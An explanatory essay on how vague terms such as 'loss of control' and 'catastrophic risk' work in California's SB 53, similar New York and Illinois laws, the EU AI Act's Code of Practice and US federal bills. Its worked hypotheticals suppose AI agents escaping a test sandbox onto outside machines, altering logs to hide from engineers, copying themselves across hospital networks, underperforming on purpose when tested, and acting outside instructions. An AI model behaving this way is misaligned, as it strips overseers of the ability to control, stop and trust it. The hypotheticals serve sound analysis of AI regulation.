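# Open-textured risk terms in AI law, such as "loss of control", and the duties that depend on them

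## What is an open-textured term, and how do rules differ from standards?

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have placed special duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies must assess severe risks from their models, plan how to reduce them, and report certain incidents to the authorities. The duties depend on a few broad terms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control". The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk". Some of these terms are loosely defined and others are not defined at all. They are hard to apply because they have what legal philosophers call open texture. A general term has open texture when its application to unforeseen cases is unsettled, however clear its core cases are.

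The following case is invented, and simpler than the real incident of July 2026 that it resembles. A company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no intended route to the internet. The agent finds a route anyway and spends two days on outside machines, without damaging anything or hurting anyone. An engineer then notices the traffic and shuts the agent down at the first attempt. Has the company "lost control" of its model? It seems so, because for two days the agent did things that nobody had authorised or knew about. But the engineer could have stopped it at any moment, which suggests that the company still had control.

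The documents around SB 53 do not help much. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) name loss of control as a catastrophic risk, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill lists, as one kind of reportable "critical safety incident", the loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". Under that wording, the company owes no report under that heading, because nobody was hurt. But a press release on the California State Senate website lists "loss of model control" among the reportable incidents without mentioning injury, and the law firm ZwillGen describes the duty as covering model behaviour that results in, or materially risks, loss of control over the system. A careful reader of the enacted text can settle whether the law requires an injury, but more reading will not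 settle whether those two days were a loss of control in the first place.

### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher of the Vienna Circle, introduced open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability" to argue against the idea that observation can conclusively verify a meaningful statement about the world. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and you go and see it. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. You could know every fact about it and still be unable to say whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody has ever had to decide what to call such a thing. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) turns this into a definition: a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic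 facts determine whether P applies to a.

Technically defined terms are open-textured too. Waismann's other example was gold, which chemists of his day could identify by its spectrum. But a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new sort of radiation. Philosophers usually reply that "gold" names a natural kind, so scientists will eventually find its true boundary (they now define it by atomic number). Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for a purpose. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. "Loss of control" looks much more like the cook's sort of category. Measuring the agent's network traffic won't show when control ended, because the answer depends on why somebody wants to know.

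They also explain when open texture shows. Words carry assumptions about which things normally go together, and open texture shows when a case has some of those things without the others. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is "mother". For most of history the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, so nobody needed to ask which of the two made her the mother. "Control" seems to work the same way. A driver who can no longer steer a car usually cannot stop it either, and finds out at once. In the sandbox case nobody was steering the agent and nobody knew about it, but anybody with access could have stopped it. Speakers can decide such a case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Legislators have the same options, and some open texture can remain after any of them.

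H.L.A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, made the idea famous among lawyers. In 1958 he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, so it falls within the core of the rule. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes are doubtful cases, which Hart called the penumbra. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart was arguing against the legal realists. He thought many of them had spent so long on difficult appeal cases that they forgot how much law works without dispute. "Loss of control" has clear cases too. If a model copies itself from server to server for a week while its developer tries and fails to shut it down, the developer has lost control on any reading of the term.

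A longer rule would not remove the problem, Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), because lawmakers cannot know every combination of facts the future will bring, and so do not fully know what they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than cars, but they had never considered a child's electric toy car. When a child brings one to the park, somebody has to decide whether quiet matters more than the toy, and that decision makes the rule's aim more definite. Lawmakers could avoid this later choice by freezing the meaning of "vehicle" from the start, but they would then be deciding "in advance, but also in the dark" about cases they cannot foresee.

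Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, thought that even the core was less secure than Hart supposed. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck mounted on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody can apply a rule, even in an apparently easy case, without asking what it is for. Schauer notes that Fuller disagreed little with Hart about the penumbra; he was attacking the idea that language by itself could fix the core.

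Knowing the purpose of the reporting duty partly resolves the sandbox case. If the duty exists to warn officials that a developer's safeguards are failing, they need to know about even a harmless escape. If it exists to record injuries, there is nothing to report. But a legislature might well have wanted both, or not have thought about it, and then the duty's aim is unclear, which is Hart's second handicap.

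### Other kinds of unclear language

Laws can be unclear in different ways that need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "vague". A word is ambiguous when it has separate meanings. Context can show which one is meant, as in a merger agreement, where "control" refers to votes and shares. In the sandbox case, the ambiguity is between two closer meanings, the power to stop a system and the activity of directing it. A drafter who notices the ambiguity can resolve it by specifying one meaning in the text.

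Words like "heap", "pink" and "tall" are vague in degree. There is no particular grain at which a pile becomes a heap. A cut-off deals with this well enough. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cut-off of $1 billion in damage. A drafter could also set a cut-off for time, such as counting only escapes that last more than 24 hours, but that would still leave open what an escape is.

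For Waismann, the real difference is that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list in advance all the ways doubt could arise. Ben-Yami, writing in the journal *Philosophical Investigations*, objects that Waismann wrongly treats open texture as merely the possibility of vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether one is a kind of the other. Drafters don't need to settle this dispute to see that a numerical threshold can resolve a boundary someone has already noticed but does little for a case nobody has imagined.

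Other terms are evaluative, such as "reasonable", "fair" and "safe". Two people can agree on every fact about a precaution and still disagree about whether it was reasonable, because they weigh safety against the burden of the precaution differently. Hart's example is the duty of care in negligence law. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is typical due care and sacrifices almost nothing, unless a man is bleeding to death in the back of the car. On its face, "loss of control" describes an event and does not require this sort of weighing. But drafters often combine the types. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", so somebody has to judge how much risk is material.

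### Rules and standards

A rule is a legal norm whose content lawmakers mostly fix before people act, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets most of its content afterwards, case by case. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow also distinguishes the two by timing in his well-known 1992 cost analysis. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating frontier AI, contrasts rules with "principles", which play roughly the same role as standards. In its account, a principle gets its content slightly earlier, when companies interpret it and act on it. The two accounts are compatible, because a driver first has to decide what speed is reasonable, and a court may later rule that he chose wrongly.

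An open-textured rule, such as Hart's park rule, is still a rule rather than a standard, even though it is unclear how it applies in some cases. Standards can also have clear cases. A duty to charge a "fair rate" is a standard, but a monopolist that charges extortionate prices for a vital service clearly breaches it, even without a court ruling. A single duty can also mix the two. If a developer must report a loss of control within 15 days, the deadline is a rule, while the trigger works much more like a standard.

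In practice there is a scale rather than two boxes. Here is one reporting duty at three levels of precision, written for illustration:

- A developer must report any serious loss of control over a model.
- A developer must report any event in which a model under test acts outside the limits of the test for more than a day.
- A developer must report any event in which a model under test connects to a machine that is not on a written list of permitted addresses.

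Under the broadest version, the company's lawyers in the sandbox case could dispute many points. Under the middle version they could dispute far fewer, though someone could still contest what the limits of the test were. Under the narrowest version, an engineer can settle the question by checking the network log. But that version also covers an agent that fetches a routine software update from an unlisted server, and it misses an agent that contacts only listed servers but persuades an employee to carry its code out of the building.

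Schuett and colleagues stress that the right level of specificity differs between requirements within the same law and can change over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. They shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

### What a precise rule has to do

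Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), divides the precision of a rule into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort. It is congruent if following it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

His example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose the policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. One version of the rule bars pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. Everybody understands it, but it grounds many pilots who should continue flying and may let some continue who should not. Another version bars anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident". This is short and close to the policymaker's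 aim, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. A third version uses tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they are laborious to use.

The conflict remains even if the regulator revises the versions. If it exempts healthy pilots from the age limit, it has to define "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is unclear, while "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" helps only somewhat, because the list does not specify how much each factor counts.

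Diver also warns against judging precision from the words alone. If everybody in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two versions would be equally transparent. As a rough measure, he suggests giving a sample of the rule's audience some hypothetical cases to decide. How often they agree with one another measures transparency, how long they take measures accessibility, and how often they give the answer the rulemaker wanted measures congruence. If compliance officers from AI companies were given the sandbox case, the rule would probably score low on transparency. Its congruence might be impossible to measure, because if the legislature never formed a view on harmless escapes, there is no wanted answer to compare with.

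### Who gives a loose term its content

A legislature, an agency or a court can decide what an open-textured term means. The legislature can define the term itself, but Schuett and colleagues observe that legislation usually takes the longest to update. It can instead delegate this to an agency, which is one of two techniques Hart describes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. For example, the legislature demands a "safe system" of work, and the state imposes no penalties until an agency has investigated the industry and issued regulations on what a safe system is. Hart's other technique leaves individuals to judge for themselves what the standard requires, subject to correction by a court, so they may learn what it required only after they have violated it. Where courts treat earlier decisions as precedents, their rulings gradually come to resemble an agency's regulations.

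Private bodies can also do some of this work. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed standard-setting body is presumed to comply with the law. An outside auditor who has to certify that a developer followed its own safety plan must decide what the words in the plan mean.

The regulated firm has to act before any of the others get involved. When the engineer shuts the agent down, someone at the company has to decide whether to file a report, with no court judgment about harmless escapes to consult and perhaps no regulation either.

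This arrangement leads to three claims about vague risk terms. The first is that vagueness leaves interpretation to developers. It is hard to dispute that developers interpret the terms first, and in their comparison, Schuett and colleagues treat interpretation by the regulated firm as a defining feature of principle-based regulation. Evidence is needed on whether anyone later checks the developer's interpretation, and how long that takes.

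Another claim is that vagueness invites minimal compliance, meaning that firms do the least that a defensible reading of the law allows. Schuett and colleagues are more guarded, expecting principles to produce too little compliance in some firms and too much in others, depending on each firm's appetite for risk. They also note that precise rules have a similar problem, because firms tick boxes and exploit loopholes, and cite the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal. Supporting the claim would therefore require evidence that firms do less under a vague duty than they would under a precise one.

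Vague terms also let enforcement adapt, because a regulator can apply them to an incident that the drafters never imagined, without waiting for an amendment. Schuett and colleagues largely accept this, and recommend that frontier AI regulation start with broad principles and become more rule-based over time. But they also assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. Their recommendation therefore depends on regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers apply the principles, and on governments urgently building the capacity for that oversight.

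## What do AI laws and codes say "loss of control" and related terms mean?

Under the enacted text of SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury", which the harmless sandbox escape did not. Summaries that omit the injury requirement may be based on older versions of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last weeks of the bill's passage, lists the changes that legislators made to answer opponents, including one that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

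The California Legislature defined twelve terms in the act, including "property" and "model weight", but not "loss of control". The EU's Code of Practice defines the term in one sentence, and a bill in the US Senate defines a "loss-of-control scenario".

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has several layers. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cost over $1 billion in damaged or lost property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

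- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Some risks are exempt, such as those from information that the public can get elsewhere in much the same form. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

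Even the numerical threshold, which looks like the firmest part of the definition, depends on what counts as a "single incident", a term the act does not define. Incidents are hard to count when an AI system can copy itself. Suppose an agent copies itself into the networks of 30 hospitals over three weeks, and two patients are seriously injured in each. The 60 injuries easily pass the threshold if this is a single incident, but if each hospital is a separate incident, none comes close.

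Other words require a judgement of degree. The act sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk, so two people who accept a developer's estimate that its model has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a mass-casualty cyberattack can still disagree about whether that risk is material. The definition also requires the developer's work to contribute "materially" to the harm. If a terrorist group gets most of its knowledge from textbooks and some troubleshooting from a model, somebody has to judge how much the troubleshooting mattered.

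The clause on evading control is the closest the act comes to describing a loss of control, but the two phrases are not quite equivalent. Evading is something the model does. If a thief copies a model and runs it on his own computers, the developer has lost control of that copy, although the model has not evaded anybody. An engineer may also still be able to switch off an agent that has evaded a monitoring tool.

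The words "or user" widen the clause further. Read literally, it covers an agent that evades a customer by carrying on after being told to stop, even if the developer could cut off the agent's access at any time.

"Control" has other meanings elsewhere in the same act. In the definition of "affiliate", it means one company's control of another, and the plural "controls" means a developer's safeguards. Courts often presume that legislators who change their wording intend a different meaning, so a lawyer could argue that a "loss of control" must differ from a model "evading the control" of its developer. Another lawyer could reply that the legislature used both phrases for the same risk. The act's findings offer only a small hint. They refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and of the examples they give, loss of control best fits a malfunction, which would make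 the thief's copy a poor example of loss of control.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gets at, alters or copies out a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
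- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, and the injury does not have to be serious. That threshold is far below the 50 people in the definition of catastrophic risk. Property damage, however, does not count. Suppose an unsupervised agent escapes from a test and wipes a payment company's records, which costs $900 million but injures nobody. This is not a reportable loss of control, and it does not seem to be a materialised catastrophic risk either, because the damage is below $1 billion. If somebody had broken a wrist because of the same escape, the developer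 would have had to report it, provided that the escape was a loss of control.

The mass-harm category is more naturally read as requiring that the harm has actually happened, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But a lawyer could also argue that a risk materialises once the dangerous event begins. On that reading, a cyberattack that might have cost $2 billion is covered even if defenders stop it at $200 million, and the $900 million case would be reportable after all.

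The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only foreseeable risks, which is awkward in a law about technology whose failures are hard to predict. Read strictly, it means that a disaster nobody could have foreseen is not the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, however large the disaster is. A court would probably avoid this result by asking whether somebody could have foreseen the general kind of event, such as a cyberattack, rather than the exact route the model took.

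Only the deception category requires no harm. The agent in the sandbox case used an open route, which involves no deception. If it had also altered its logs so that the engineers' screens looked normal, the category might apply. The company could point out that it was running an evaluation at the time, but if the test was designed to measure programming skill and not to elicit deception, the exemption probably fails. The company would then have to decide whether the altered logs are evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase, though the obvious one is the developer's own last risk assessment.

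From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under the legislature's sensible criteria for this work, companies should be able to tell early and easily whether the law covers them, and outsiders should be able to check. These are close to the qualities that Diver wants in a precise rule. But the legislature applied them only to the question of which companies the law covers, and did not ask the department to review "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control" in the same way.

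An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators replaced this power with the department's recommendations. The committee describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

### New York and Illinois copy the wording

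New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that use California's definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois followed on 6 July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common model for state regulation.

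The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's clause on evading control and its four kinds of critical safety incident. A loss of control still has to cause death or bodily injury to count, and neither law's list of definitions includes the term. Companies benefit because they can work with one set of definitions in all three states, and a court ruling in one state may persuade judges in another. But the two laws also repeat the gaps in California's, so the $900 million escape is not covered in New York or Illinois either.

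New York's findings mention catastrophic risks but omit California's list of examples, so they don't suggest that loss of control is a type of malfunction. Another difference is that in both of the newer laws, the duty to report can begin before the developer is certain that an incident has happened, as long as it knows facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. This helps when the facts are unclear, for example when a hospital has not yet confirmed why a patient was hurt, but it helps little when the meaning of the term is in doubt. In the sandbox case, the engineers know exactly what the agent did, and more evidence would not help them decide whether to call it a loss of control.

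The states also differ in who can clarify what "loss of control" means. New York's arrangement is the broadest of the three, because the legislature created an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. The office could plausibly issue a rule on what counts as a loss of control, though a rule that ignored the words "causing death or bodily injury" would be harder to justify. It may also consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it ask about harmless escapes without calling them critical safety incidents. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency must include any recommended updates to the act in a yearly report, starting in 2029. These recommendations are not limited to questions of scope, so the agency could propose a definition of loss of control, but the legislature would have to pass it.

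### The EU defines loss of control, but as a kind of risk

In the EU's AI Act, the special duties for advanced models depend on the term "systemic risk". Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce it, and to report serious incidents. Article 3(65) defines the term, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers severe risks, breaks the definition down into essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. These characteristics don't include a minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage.

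The rules come closest to a numerical test in deciding which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter warned, in a statement published with it, that this figure was becoming outdated. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The chairs preferred to rely on the core of the legal definition, which concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This looser wording is harder to apply than a number, but it adjusts as the technology advances and, in this case at least, seems to have lasted better.

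The AI Act's articles do not define loss of control. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text before the articles, mentions unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. This list draws on Recital 110 and international approaches.

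The European Commission's final text defines loss-of-control risks as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking behaviour and resistance to having goals changed.

This settles part of the ambiguity in the word "control". What matters is whether people are able to direct or stop the model, and not whether anyone is in fact directing it. On that view the company in the sandbox case has a good argument, because the engineer shut the agent down at the first attempt. But the definition leaves plenty to argue about:

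- It is unclear whether people must lose all of the listed abilities or just one. The company could shut its agent down, but it may not have been able to keep it inside the test.
- "Reliably" has no measure. One successful shutdown does not show that the next would work, especially against a model that has learned how the first one happened.
- An engineer who does not know that an agent has escaped has the means to stop it but no reason to use them. The definition does not specify whether an ability counts when nobody knows that it is needed.
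- "Humans" could mean the developer's staff or anyone at all. If criminals steal a model and run it competently, some humans can still direct it.

The Code includes instructions for doubtful cases like these. Signatories agree to read its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and to interpret its list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. They also agree to follow any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. This emphasis on purpose probably favours a broad reading of "loss of control", since a company that assesses a risk too narrowly may miss the danger, which is worse than losing some time on too wide an assessment.

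The definition also serves only to tell companies which risk to assess before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to decide whether control was lost in a particular incident. The reporting duty depends on another term, "serious incident", which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Loss of control is not on the list. A company in Europe could therefore have to report the $900 million escape because of the damage, whether or not it counted as a loss of control.

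The Code also sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which covers cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights out of secure storage. Signatories must report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. If the agent in the sandbox case broke into the outside machines, this category seems to fit the incident better than any in SB 53.

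The company's lawyers could still argue that a cybersecurity breach with no further harm is not a "serious incident". Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the same term, and Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. But the signatories agreed to a text that expressly names such breaches, and they agreed to read it in light of its purpose. This second argument looks stronger for a company that has signed the Code, but neither is conclusive.

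If the company wins that argument, the escape may still be a "near miss", which the European Commission defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. They also include data on near misses in a serious incident report if they detect a related pattern. A near miss alone does not start a reporting deadline.

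The Code and SB 53 also treat deception differently. SB 53 leaves "deceptive techniques" undefined. The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that detects it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The Code's definition doesn't require showing what a model intended, but it may exclude a single successful lie, which SB 53's wording could cover.

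### Two federal proposals

Proposals in Congress draft the same duty in other ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) is a bill that Representative Lori Trahan has posted on her website, in a text dated 22 July 2026. It follows the state laws closely and lists four critical safety incidents, but it omits the harm conditions from two of them. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts whether or not anyone is hurt, and the full loss-of-control entry is "Loss of control of such model".

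Without those few words, whether the company must report the sandbox case depends only on whether there was a loss of control. Under the state laws, the company doesn't have to decide this, because there is no injury.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines an "adverse AI incident" as one that involves any of several things, including a "loss-of-control scenario", a risk that a foreign adversary will turn a system into a weapon, and a threat to critical infrastructure. Most of these are dangers rather than completed harms, so the definition doesn't depend on a count of casualties.

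The bill also defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system behaves in certain ways. U.S. Congress also defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators. The EU's Code instead defines loss of control by what people can no longer do. The two kinds of definition can require different evidence. An engineer can look for listed behaviours in a log, even if the model was easy to stop throughout, but somebody may have to try stopping a model to find out whether people still can.

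As in California, the bill's provision for updating definitions deals with scope. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system", but it would take effect only after the U.S. Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The table compares the instruments. Courts can interpret any of these texts once they are in force, so the last column lists only bodies other than courts.

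| Instrument | Wording on control | Harm threshold | Words that need judgement | Who else may clarify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Risk: model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Incident: "loss of control", undefined | Risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Loss-of-control incident: any death or bodily injury | Foreseeable, material, meaningful, expert-level | The legislature. The Department of Technology advises only on which models and developers are covered |
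| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same, plus "reasonable belief" as a trigger for reporting | An office in the Department of Financial Services, by rules that implement the act |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same, plus "reasonable belief" as the trigger for reporting | The legislature, on recommendations from the emergency management agency |
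| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk: humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Not a separate kind of incident | No number for systemic risk. Serious incidents depend on listed harms, and the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Significant, high-impact, reliably, serious | The AI Office, by guidance. The Commission can also update the Code |
| Frontier Act (federal bill text, July 2026) | Incident: "Loss of control of such model" | None for a loss-of-control incident | Materially | Congress, before it passes any bill |
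| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Incident that involves a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines by the system's behaviour | None for a loss-of-control scenario | Risk, threat, significant | Congress. The Secretary of Energy may propose changes only to which systems are covered |

### A precise threshold beside an undefined event

The three state laws combine a fairly exact harm condition with an event that nobody has defined. The harm condition removes most of the cases in which the event's vagueness would matter.

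The loss-of-control category does not apply if nobody is hurt, and a company can establish that without deciding what "control" means. If more than 50 people are seriously injured, another part of the law will often cover the event. For example, an unsupervised cyberattack on that scale can be a materialised catastrophic risk whether or not the model evaded anyone. The meaning of "loss of control" therefore matters mainly when an event injures between one and 50 people and involves neither stolen weights nor deception.

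Within that range, the meaning of "loss of control" still affects which incidents count as critical safety incidents. For example, a hospital might use a frontier model to schedule operations. The model misreads a note and postpones an urgent operation, and the patient suffers lasting harm. Nobody intended this or noticed in time. If "loss of control" means any harmful behaviour that the people in charge did not intend, this is a critical safety incident, and so is every other AI error that injures someone. If it means that the model escaped from human direction, the scheduling error is an ordinary malfunction. Most people would probably choose the narrower meaning, but they would be less sure how to classify the error if the model had postponed the operation after being told not to, or to free up a theatre for a goal of its own.

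The harm condition is clear about what a death is but less exact about what causes one. If an escaped agent slows down a hospital's network, an ambulance goes to another hospital and the patient dies on the way, someone has to decide whether the loss of control counts as "causing" the death.

The main drawback of the injury condition is that it excludes the incidents that would give the earliest warning. The California Legislature says in its findings that reports should keep officials informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help the government respond when models develop threatening capabilities. This suggests that reporting a harmless sandbox escape would serve the law's purpose, since the escape is good evidence of an emerging risk. Yet the text excludes such an escape unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. In Diver's terms, the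 injury condition is transparent and accessible, but it fits poorly with what the legislature wanted. A court could use the findings to choose between two readings of an unclear phrase, but it could hardly use them to delete the words "causing death or bodily injury".

Dropping the injury condition, as the Frontier Act text does, allows a rule to cover a harmless escape, but the rule could also cover trivial events. Suppose an agent told to edit ten files edits an eleventh, and its user clicks "undo". The agent was briefly outside human direction, and without an injury condition, only the meaning of "loss of control" could exclude the case. Drafters who remove the harm threshold therefore have much more reason to define the term. They could also require reports of a narrower event that an engineer can observe, as the Code does when it names a model's copying of its own weights.

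## Who decides first what the terms require?

The definitions of an incident matter once something has gone wrong. Long before that, a developer has to decide how it will look for a risk of losing control, how much of that risk is too much, and what it will do if the risk exceeds that level. Under both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, the developer answers most of these questions itself, in its frontier AI framework.

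### Rules that firms write for themselves

Regulators were using this technique long before AI. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed it in 2003 under the name management-based regulation. For example, a food regulator requires each cannery to work out where contamination could enter its process, write a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan. The regulator could instead prescribe the equipment in every cannery, or limit the bacteria in the finished tins and leave the method to the firm.

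Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited industries where firms differ too much to follow one set of instructions and regulators cannot easily measure the result they want. Frontier AI seems to be such an industry. No inspector can test a model for loss-of-control risk the way a laboratory tests canned food for bacteria. But an inspector who cannot measure the risk will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

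In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a stricter arrangement called enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes rules to suit its own business and submits them to an agency, which approves them or sends them back to be strengthened. The firm's compliance staff do most of the daily policing, and the state can punish the firm for breaking the rules it wrote.

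Unlike this scheme, SB 53 does not require an official to approve a developer's framework in advance. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires every large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to write a framework and comply with it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer does not comply.

The EU is somewhat closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's model. The policy brief *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) lists the AI Office's powers over providers. The office can demand information, evaluate models, ask for stronger safeguards, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In extreme cases it can call for a model's removal from the market. But a company submits its safety report when it releases a model or shortly afterwards, so the office will often be reacting to decisions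 the company has already made.

### From the risk to the report

The table follows the term "loss of control" through the developer's duties. In the EU, the AI Office can challenge the developer at any step, so the column on overruling covers only California.

| Step | Who supplies the content in California | Who can overrule the developer there | Who supplies the content under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
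| Identify the risk | The legislature, by defining catastrophic risk | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The Code's drafters, by making loss of control a risk that every signatory must assess |
| Set a threshold | The developer | Probably nobody, if the framework describes a threshold at all | The developer |
| Choose safeguards | The developer | A court, but only if the developer breaks its own framework | The developer, within a duty to use state-of-the-art measures |
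| Publish | The developer, which may redact secrets | A court, if a document is missing or a statement is misleading | The developer, which also reports to the AI Office |
| Report an incident | The developer, by deciding whether the event qualifies | A court, if the developer should have reported | The developer |

Developers have the most freedom over thresholds. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten matters, including defining the thresholds it uses. Suppose the company in the sandbox case decides that a model is dangerous only once it can survive undetected on outside machines for 30 days. Its agent lasted two days, so the company adds no safeguards. Officials might find this threshold absurdly high, but the act sets no minimum standard for thresholds. Their best argument would be that the thresholds are supposed to identify capabilities that "could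 pose a catastrophic risk", and that two days is long enough for a catastrophe.

The Code similarly leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The framework copies the Code's definition of loss of control but has to invent the risk tiers, which METR notes are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice". One of its tiers for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer could set the threshold at two hours or forty instead.

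Developers also largely choose their own safeguards. Soder and Prović observe that the Code requires state-of-the-art mitigations without specifying which ones. SB 53 requires only that a developer describe how it approaches "applying mitigations". Outside checks are largely up to the developer too. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors. SB 53 requires no annual audit, but a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

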